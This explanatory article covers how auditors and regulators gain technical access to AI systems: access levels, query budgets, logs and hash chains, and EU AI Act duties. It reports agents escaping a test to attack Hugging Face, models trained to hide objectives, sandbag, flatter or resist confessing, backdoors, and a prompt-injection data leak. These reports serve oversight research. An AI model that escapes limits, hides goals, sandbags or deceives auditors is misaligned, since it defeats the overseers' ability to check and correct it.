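# How auditors and regulators get technical access to AI systems

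## What it means for an AI system to be open to outside oversight

Outside oversight of artificial intelligence means that people who do not work for an AI company examine that company and its systems. It may be an audit that the company commissions, an inspection by a government authority, an academic study or an inquiry after an accident. All of these are difficult because the company holds most of what an examiner would need to see. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Developers who give more access typically do so under one-off contracts, and the public rarely learns the terms.

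Oversight interoperability is the ability of an outside body to connect to an AI system, obtain evidence from it and interpret that evidence, through agreed interfaces, formats and procedures. The word interoperability comes from computing, where it describes systems that can exchange data and use it. In oversight, one party is an institution, so interoperability depends on the overseer's staff and legal powers as well as on the company's software.

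An overseer usually connects to a model, the trained core of an AI system, which turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who holds them can run the model and change it. Internal activations are the numbers the model computes between input and output, and they sometimes carry information that is missing from the answer. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights and can change the model's behaviour, for instance by making it less likely to refuse requests. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another and receive answers.

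### Three layers

Public administrations had to connect separate institutions long before AI companies did. The European Commission's *Interoperability layers*, a chapter of guidance on linking public services across the EU, separates legal, organisational, semantic and technical interoperability. These are separate because, as an EU policy text on EU Monitor explains, a working connection is not enough unless both sides understand the data in the same way and somebody has the right to access and reuse them. AI oversight can combine the legal and organisational layers into one institutional layer, because a right of access is of little use without an office to exercise it. The other two are a technical layer and an evidential layer, which corresponds to the semantic one.

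An investigation at OpenAI gives an idea of what outside oversight involves. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line) escaped the limits of a test at OpenAI and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, then spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their account.

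The technical layer is an interface that works at the volume and speed the job requires. The three researchers had far more material than they could read, so they analysed it with an OpenAI model through its API. OpenAI gave them free credits, of which they estimate they used about $400,000 worth, and raised the limit on how fast they could send requests when they asked. The same interface would have been much less useful with an ordinary customer's limits.

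The evidential layer consists of records and measurements that an outsider can interpret. The European Commission describes this as "what is sent is what is understood". OpenAI's transcripts of the agents' work showed roughly when each run began and ended but not when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to build a method for reconstructing those times before they could establish the order of events. Test results can also be hard to interpret. A score alone on a test of hacking skill does not show which model took it, what tools the model had, or whether the test bears on real attacks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), therefore advises evaluators to state why they built a test, what aspect of the system it is meant to examine, and which contexts the results apply to.

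The institutional layer, which is the least visible in a technical demonstration, consists of a legal right to the evidence, a named recipient, a procedure and competent staff. The legal right matters when the company would rather not cooperate. The procedure sets deadlines, confidentiality rules and who may read the result. As for staff, the European Commission lists a lack of in-house skills among the barriers to interoperability even between public bodies, which have no trade secrets to protect from one another.

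### The outside parties and what each needs

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely. Brundage and colleagues, most of whom work at organisations with a stake in the subject, propose stricter definitions. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers both, and an audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party gives assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard.

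A commissioned auditor needs a standard to check the company against and access to material the company does not publish. For developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The list is long because the auditor examines the whole company. A model used only internally can also cause harm, and tests of public products would not reveal that harm.

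An evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do, and may or may not be acting as an auditor. Evaluators need the right version of the model, enough queries, known test conditions and, for some questions, a view of the internals. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets a baseline of independence, access and transparency for this work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. Broadly, auditors examine these as well, while evaluators do not. British and American state institutes have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, work on common methods through the network behind NAAIMES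 (2026), a best-practice document on third-party evaluators.

Regulators must make decisions that can withstand legal challenge, often about many companies at once, so they need comparable records and a clear basis in law. Under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), they can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

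Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a vetted researcher is one the authorities have approved to receive non-public data from large online platforms. Researchers pursue their own questions, which the company and the regulator may not have thought of. They need an approval procedure, a safe way to handle the data and protection from lawsuits. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, explains why: researchers could face claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement, companies could have their trade secrets exposed and their controls against misuse weakened, and people whose details are in the data could lose their privacy.

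An incident investigator reconstructs a single event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sends a user's private information to a stranger because someone has hidden an instruction in a web page. To find the cause, an investigator must know whether the company's software filtered incoming text, what the page contained and how the agent interpreted it. Ezell and colleagues conclude from cases like this that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. AI incident databases seldom contain this information, because they are voluntary and draw largely on public reports. Unlike other overseers, an investigator also depends on logs the company kept before the incident, since no power of access can recover logs that were not kept.

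### Neighbouring ideas

Publishing information is the practice most similar to being open to outside oversight, but a company may post a long safety report that nobody has the task of checking. In a widely used analysis of public accountability, the political scientist Mark Bovens treats such openness as only a precondition for accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular body (Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*).

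Explainability means making the workings of a system understandable to people. It helps auditors, but an audit does not require it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system to undergo independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. For example, an auditor can measure how often a system rejects qualified applicants without knowing why it rejects them. Auditability in this sense is close to oversight interoperability, but it describes only the system and the processes around it, while interoperability also covers the overseer.

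In the technology industry, "AI interoperability" mostly refers to connections between products. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes two prominent protocols: Google's Agent-to-Agent, through which agents exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which links AI systems to outside databases and tools. An agent can comply fully with both protocols even if nobody outside the company running it can see what it does.

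Lawyers and trade officials use "interoperability" in another sense, to mean the compatibility of different countries' rules. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that a medical algorithm built to satisfy EU data rules may face conflicting requirements elsewhere. Compatible laws could let one audit count in several countries, but even countries with identical statutes could lack officials able to open a log file.

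### Three hard cases

A public chatbot that anyone may query is more open to outside oversight than it may seem. The NTIA accepts that inputs and outputs may be all a researcher needs to find unlawful discrimination, and experiments support this. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. For estimating the gap in a model's average predictions between two groups, queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals. The audited models in that experiment were small classifiers trained on synthetic data, so the result may not fully apply to a commercial chatbot. For detecting lies by large language models, some access to the internals made an important difference.

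The public chatbot is open to oversight on some questions about its outputs but almost nothing else. Outsiders can't examine the models that the company keeps for its own use, or the versions with fewer safeguards that it offers to selected customers. No institutional arrangement protects the tester's access either, so the tester has no right to continue and may be breaking the terms of service.

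A large disclosure counts as evidence for oversight only if the recipient can search it, connect it to a particular version of the system and ask what it means. If a company answers a regulator's request with 10,000 pages of PDF, the regulator may be no wiser. The investigators at OpenAI received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up, and some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long. They could work with this material because they could search it by program, trace a message back to the agent that wrote it, question nine OpenAI researchers and ask for further data. Even so, they had to rely on AI analysis that they knew to be error-prone, and they say they probably missed some of its mistakes. A regulator with a stack of PDFs also has too much to read, but has few of these ways to handle it. The pages also go out of date.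 Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it.

The last case is a perfect interface that no authority has the staff to use. By the definition above, the system is not open to oversight, because no outside body can obtain and interpret the evidence. The company has done its part, which matters for assigning blame, but still no one is overseeing the system. Such a shortage of staff is plausible. When the EU gained the power to demand access to models in August 2026, the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 when the unit for regulation and compliance is included, with about 40 more posts to come in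 2027. The think tank Pour Demain, in a study cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A team of 36 can examine some models well but cannot examine all of them continuously, so choosing which ones to leave out becomes a policy decision.

### When a scheme of access works

The three layers describe what has to be in place. Bovens's account of accountability helps in judging whether an arrangement then works. He argues that in a relationship of accountability, someone must explain and justify their conduct to a particular forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. Applied to AI, this means that a scheme of outside access works if it delivers access in a usable form and in time, if the overseer rather than the company chooses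 what to look at, and if the findings have consequences.

The condition about choice goes further than Bovens's right to ask questions. A company that selects the evidence can answer every question about it truthfully and still keep the overseer from finding problems. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) judges an assessment's independence by who controls which systems it includes, what questions the assessors may ask and how much of the findings is made public.

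Bovens counts bad publicity and the blocking of a decision as consequences, not only fines. Another body may impose them, as when a parliament acts on the report of an ombudsman who has no power to punish. For Bovens, sanctions must be possible, even if nobody ever applies them. In AI, the consequences are often vague. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how companies should disclose the results of external evaluations or act on them.

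The Hugging Face investigation meets this test unevenly. Access was good and improved with time. The original plan was for two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and they expanded and revised their report each time. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by searching for agents that had used the message board. The researchers had less freedom to choose what to investigate. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The effectiveness of the company's safeguards was outside the scope. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. There is least to report on consequences. OpenAI's plans to fix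 the problems were also outside the scope, and Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law. The investigators' main means of influence was publicity, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information they published, except the outline of the terms. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

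## How much access an auditor needs

The investigators at OpenAI had many records but little time, and they could not query the main model involved. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it, and time as separate dimensions. The paper is for evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons, but other audits depend on the same three things.

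### Model access, information and time

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access come from software testing. An evaluator with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or controls, such as log-probabilities (which give the probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment it produced) or the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers the whole model, including the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output.

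Even black-box access can include much more than a customer gets. A company can let the evaluator query versions saved earlier in training, or a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also show the evaluator the reasoning the model writes before answering, and let them switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. An evaluator who has only the public product can't tell from a refusal whether the model could answer without these safeguards.

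Information about the model covers its training data, the set-up in which it will run, the company's own test results and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues grade access to each from minimal to comprehensive. With minimal access to internal tests, the evaluator gets only an assurance from the company, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. With comprehensive access, the evaluator reads the full internal reports and the transcripts behind them. Evaluators can use this information to decide what to test, for instance by planning biology tests around the share of the training data that deals with pathogens.

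The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic gave the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less mostly rely on ready-made tests because they have no time to design new ones or repeat failed runs.

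The timing of access also matters. Outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some risks, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been preparing to place its own evaluators inside AI companies, but the Hugging Face case does support it.

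### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the company discloses | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, earlier versions and a helpful-only version; read the reasoning; switch off classifiers | System prompt and tools; sensitive topics in the training data; assertions about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
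| AL2 | Fine-tune on custom data; change how the model selects words; see log-probabilities and classifier responses | Configuration of tools and settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Read and change activations; use gradients; fine-tune towards a custom goal; inspect classifiers directly | Detailed contents of datasets; full internal test reports; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

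At AL1, an evaluator can find obvious vulnerabilities and give basic assurance. AL2 allows more targeted work, such as fine-tuning a model to see whether a dangerous ability the company trained away returns. At AL3, the evaluator can also search the model's internals for abilities that never appear in its answers.

The levels are meant to clarify the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code says this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but does not spell out what each would involve. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice and treat it as the minimum for signatories. They match AL2 to the state of the art, because companies have granted most of its elements at some point, and AL3 to more innovative methods, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box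 access on a closed model. This is their reading of the Code, based on public information, and they say that others may read it differently. Because best practice means what developers generally accept, this reading lets companies partly set the standard that regulators will hold them to.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. Later, in November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors who will work inside the company. However, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

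### What a week of queries can show

The number of queries an auditor can send limits what the auditor can conclude. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 exchanges. If the exchanges are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful behaviour in n of them is (1 − p)^n, where p is the rate, here 1/10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the auditor must reduce that probability to 0.05, which takes n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) queries. When p is small, this is close to 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3. In this example, the auditor needs 29,956 queries, or roughly 30,000.

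How long an auditor needs to send all its queries depends on how fast it is allowed to send them. The table uses three hypothetical rate limits and counts 20 business days as 28 calendar days, because a program can also send queries on weekends.

| Limit | Time to send 30,000 queries | Chance of seeing the behaviour in one week | Chance in 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 300 days | 7% | 24% |
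| 1,000 a day | 30 days | 50% | 94% |
| 10,000 a day | 3 days | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An auditor limited to 1,000 queries a day has about an even chance of seeing, within a week, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries. If the behaviour doesn't appear that week, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 2,300. A product that handles a million exchanges a day could therefore still show the behaviour more than 400 times daily.

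Agents make the problem worse because one trial may take an hour. An auditor who runs 100 such trials at once, day and night, completes 16,800 in a week and has an 81% chance of seeing the behaviour. An auditor who runs one at a time completes only 168, and the chance is less than 2%.

These figures are also optimistic because they assume that the auditor recognises the behaviour when it occurs. About three of the 30,000 answers would be real cases, and a screening program that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless answers would add about 300 false alarms. The figures also assume that the test prompts resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it can detect a test. An auditor who wants the same confidence in each of 50 languages needs 1.5 million queries.

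Deeper access can reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can measure directly how likely the model is to give a certain answer, without waiting for it to do so. The evaluator can also search for prompts that make a rare behaviour more common, and gradients help with this search. If a certain kind of prompt raises the rate to 1 in 100, about 300 queries are enough to observe the behaviour.

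### The dispute of 2024

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. At the time, outside audits of the leading models consisted almost entirely of sending prompts and reading replies. The paper argues that such tests can prove a failure exists, but that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule one out. For example, a backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger, and 30,000 ordinary prompts may never contain the trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

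Casper and colleagues gave an example of what access to a model's internals could add. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics can, with black-box access, only collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to the activations lets the auditor also test whether a classifier can detect from them that the user mentioned being conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model has nothing to base that kind of pandering on. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the methods for such checks were imperfect. They also argued for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, data and internal test results.

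Other researchers put more weight on the drawbacks of asking for too much access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that black-box access was the necessary minimum, since it shows how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting every component, and think it "more than enough" in many cases. They add that auditors can conclude little from training data alone, since the same data can produce both a discriminatory and a non-discriminatory system.

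The two sides contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest, because a minimum level of access isn't necessarily sufficient. Neither side had measurements of how much each kind of access improves an audit.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Cen later worked with Goyal and a third co-author on the November 2026 experiments with simulated auditors. They train an auditor network for every combination of access, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute (the network's size), and score it on cases it has not seen. They then draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. Where a line slopes, an auditor can make up for having less of one resource by having more of another. In each task, access starts with only the model's answer, then adds its confidence in that answer, then its hidden layers (the intermediate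 stages of its computation), beginning with the one nearest the output.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, rewarding the gap in some and penalising it in others, and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. A larger auditor network reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, and for networks above a moderate size, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large network, the auditor could estimate the gap accurately from the model's predictions alone, as one would expect, because the gap is defined by those predictions.

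In another task, the auditor had to detect when the developer had returned the model's response to a different input. The experiment used 1,500 more small classifiers, with between 1 and 1,400 queries to each. The auditor's score, AUROC, is the chance that the auditor rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only predictions scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the network. Seeing the model's confidence score added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data improved the AUROC little.

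Even with full access, the average was only around 0.7, though this includes auditors with a single query, who did little better than chance. The result also depends on careful cheating, since the researchers chose substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the real one. When they chose substitutes more crudely, the confidence score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost every time.

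The remaining task used the real language models Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of weights). Each had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under a hidden instruction to deceive, and the auditor had to spot the lies after training on between 100 and 3,000 labelled transcripts. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for an auditor with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. An auditor with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making the auditor network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

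Whether more transcripts could make up for less access depended on the model. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.88, higher than the 0.85 for 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. On Qwen, the same two scores were 0.88 and 0.98, so the extra transcripts did not make up for the missing layer. A regulator who based an access rule on one model could easily get it wrong for the next.

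The lie detectors also generalised poorly. Detectors with full access and the most training data scored 0.99 on the kinds of lies they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. The detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance in one new setting, where a model gave a wrong answer to a question about hazardous material because the user had mentioned a harmful purpose. More training data often made the detectors worse at catching new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for other reasons.

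These numbers don't show how much access a real audit would need. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks take only five numbers as input. The researchers also knew the right answers and used them to train the auditor, whereas a real auditor doesn't have a thousand similar models with known faults to practise on. Access meant only reading layers, so the simulated auditors could not fine-tune a model, look at its training data or choose the next query based on the last answer, which are among the main reasons for wanting white-box access. Still, the experiments show that the value of access depends on the question being audited. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one dimension of access can replace another, and the results support them for manipulated answers but not for fairness.

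### Searching for something hidden

Fairness is easy to define in advance, but auditors face a harder problem when they don't know what they are looking for. Researchers have studied this problem through auditing games, in which one group plants a secret in a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game led by Samuel Marks, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and gave it additional training to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that had only an API did not. This is thin evidence, since only one team worked through the API. The game also does not show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, and the data may directly reveal an objective that was planted through training.

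*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, in which auditors tried to detect sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms to conceal what it can do. The auditors lost. They had five models, some of which were sandbagging, and 160 person-hours, about a week's work for a team of four. Using prompts, transcripts and some internal signals, they classified one of the five correctly. Black-box methods failed. The internal signals were more informative but raised false alarms about models that were not sandbagging. The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

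Training was the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the underperforming models to their full ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it worked better for finding out what a model can do than for proving that the model had been hiding it. With one team and so few models, the game can't yield reliable error rates. A model deliberately trained to underperform may also be harder to catch than one that comes to underperform without anyone intending it.

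A larger experiment complicates the case for white-box access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent played the auditor, with a different tool each time and ten guesses at the end. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58%, was a black-box one. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. On the easier models, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

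Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the agent often ignoring a useful tool or misreading its output. One white-box method, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, made models report faults they did not have, and the agent spent time on these false leads. The agent ran on a small model, so a more capable auditor might do better. The main results also come from variants of a single base model, and behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves. The most successful tool required control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window does not offer, so an auditor with a customer's account might not be able to use it.

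The 2024 argument has therefore held up in part. Outputs alone have proved weak evidence when a model or its developer may be hiding something. But access to a model's internals improves an audit only if the auditor has methods that work on them, and for some hidden behaviours a well-designed black-box search still finds more.

### The companies' objection and the safeguards

Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors access. Competitors would like to know how a company builds its models, and a thief who copied the weights would have the model itself. In 2021, while the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have wanted a large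 say in what outside evaluators publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets.

Some of the risks of giving auditors access are technical and well documented. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. An outsider could use gradients and activations to reconstruct parts of a model, possibly including its weights. A helpful-only version would be valuable to anyone planning a cyberattack, as would a list of the weaknesses that evaluators have found in the safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Cen and colleagues think that describing the training procedure gives away more than any other kind of disclosure.

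Even black-box access carries some risk, because a developer can copy a stronger model by training a new one on its outputs, a process called distillation. Cen and colleagues note that unlimited queries would in theory allow someone to fully rebuild any model, and suggest that a cap on the auditor's queries might be appropriate. But a cap makes rare behaviours harder to find. With a limit of 5,000 queries, an auditor would have a 39% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 exchanges. A cap also does little to protect a model already on sale, since any customer can collect its outputs. It makes more sense for unreleased models and helpful-only versions.

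The usual reply is that auditors can work on a model without taking it away. Casper and colleagues describe an API through which an auditor runs white-box tests while the weights stay on the company's servers. In another design, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and the company runs them on the real one. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor, could protect both sides. Auditors can also visit the company's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues add precautions that are routine in other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires and a log of everything the auditor opens.

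Contracts and law can address much of the remaining risk of leaks. Financial auditors see their clients' secrets under confidentiality clauses, professional standards and, in the United States, statutory rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that under similar rules an AI auditor would be no more likely to leak than an employee, and perhaps less likely, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another.

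These safeguards address concerns about theft better than the other concerns. When Casper and colleagues wrote, building an API that was both secure and flexible enough for serious auditing was still an open research problem. Supervising evaluators takes staff time that the company may not have to spare. Confidentiality clauses protect trade secrets but can also keep findings from the public. It is also not always obvious which requests are dangerous. Sharing a small portion of the weights may be harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the dispute. Where access is voluntary, the company can refuse a request without any such procedure.

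## Logs and documents that outsiders can read

An auditor with full white-box access can test how a model behaves today, but those tests won't show what a deployed system did last month. A deployed system includes instructions, tools, permissions and connected data as well as a model, and the company may have changed any of them since. Even if nothing has changed, the same request may produce a different answer, because most language models generate text partly at random. An agent's behavior also depends on what it finds. If it read a web page in October that has since been edited, nobody can recreate what it saw unless someone kept a copy.

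Outsiders need records made at the time to reconstruct past events. Event logs show what the system did and when. A version history shows which model, instructions and safeguards were running on a given day, and test results show what the company knew about that version. Incident reports describe what went wrong and how the company responded. Technical documentation explains how the system should work, and the other records may be hard to interpret without it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should examine both how an organisation built a system and the results, since neither is sufficient alone. Their method also includes interviews, because documents leave out much of what staff and users know.

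Many companies don't have good records to show. According to Verma and colleagues, developers often see documentation as time-consuming and optional, and many organisations lack effective logging.

### One entry in an agent's log

Suppose that an employer uses an AI agent to sort job applications, and on 3 March 2028 the agent rejects an applicant, who complains. In June, an inspector asks for the log. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, and the European Commission has confirmed that the Act's rules for AI systems also apply to agents. A good log entry for the rejection might look like this:

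| Field | Value | What the inspector can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2028-03-03, 14:07:22 UTC | When the agent acted, and what it did just before and after |
| Model version | screener 4.2.1 | Whether the company had tested this version |
| Instructions in force | prompt 31 | What the employer had told the agent to do, if someone kept the text of prompt 31 |
| Tool called | set status of application 20551 to "rejected" | What the agent did, and to whom |
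| Permission relied on | rule 12: may reject if score is below 40 | Whether the agent could act without a person's approval |
| Outcome | success | Whether the database accepted the change |

The inspector still doesn't know why the applicant scored below 40. The company could also log the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, but that reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the decision. The inspector also can't tell whether the agent rejects older applicants more often, because checking that would require thousands of entries and the applicants' ages. The permission field doesn't show who approved rule 12 or whether the rule is lawful. "Success" doesn't show whether the applicant received a notice, or whether a recruiter later reversed the decision.

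Other records could fill some of these gaps. The technical documentation should explain how the agent calculates scores, and a version history should contain prompt 31 and the name of whoever approved rule 12.

### Making tampering visible

A company under investigation may want to edit its log, but cryptographic hashing can make such edits detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the data gives a completely different hash, and cryptographers know of no practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

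A hash chain uses this property to link the entries of a log:

1. The logging software combines the first entry with a fixed starting value and computes a hash, h₁.
2. It joins h₁ to the second entry and computes h₂, and continues in the same way. For entry number n, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ), where H is the hash function, eₙ is the entry and ‖ means joining the two together.
3. At regular intervals, such as every hour, the software sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, for instance a regulator.
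4. Later, an inspector recomputes the chain from the entries and compares the result with the hash that the regulator received.

Each hash depends on every entry before it. If the rejection is entry 5,000 and the regulator holds the hash of entry 6,000, changing "rejected" to "on hold" alters every hash from 5,000 onwards, and the comparison fails. It also fails if someone deletes or reorders entries. The hash has to be held outside the company, which could otherwise edit the entry and recompute the rest of the chain in less than a second. In the 1990s, a company called Surety solved this problem by printing its hashes in the classified section of *The New York Times*.

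With a simple chain, the inspector needs every entry since the last trusted hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until only one hash remains. The inspector can then check one entry out of a million with about 20 hashes, without seeing the other entries.

A matching hash proves only that the entries have not changed since the company sent the hash. The entries may have been false from the start, and if the company sends hashes hourly, it has up to an hour to rewrite them. It could also keep two logs and send hashes of one to the regulator and hashes of the other to an auditor. The regulator and the auditor would notice only if they compared the hashes. Above all, a hash chain can't show that a log is complete, because an action the software never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the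 software numbers only what it records. To find omissions, an inspector needs records that the company doesn't control, such as the emails that applicants received.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to the companies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market, which the Act calls providers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording.

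| Article | What the provider must do | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date | 10 years, under Article 18 |
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | See Article 19 |
| 18 | Keep the technical documentation, quality-management documents, certifiers' decisions and declaration of conformity available to authorities | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
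| 19 | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
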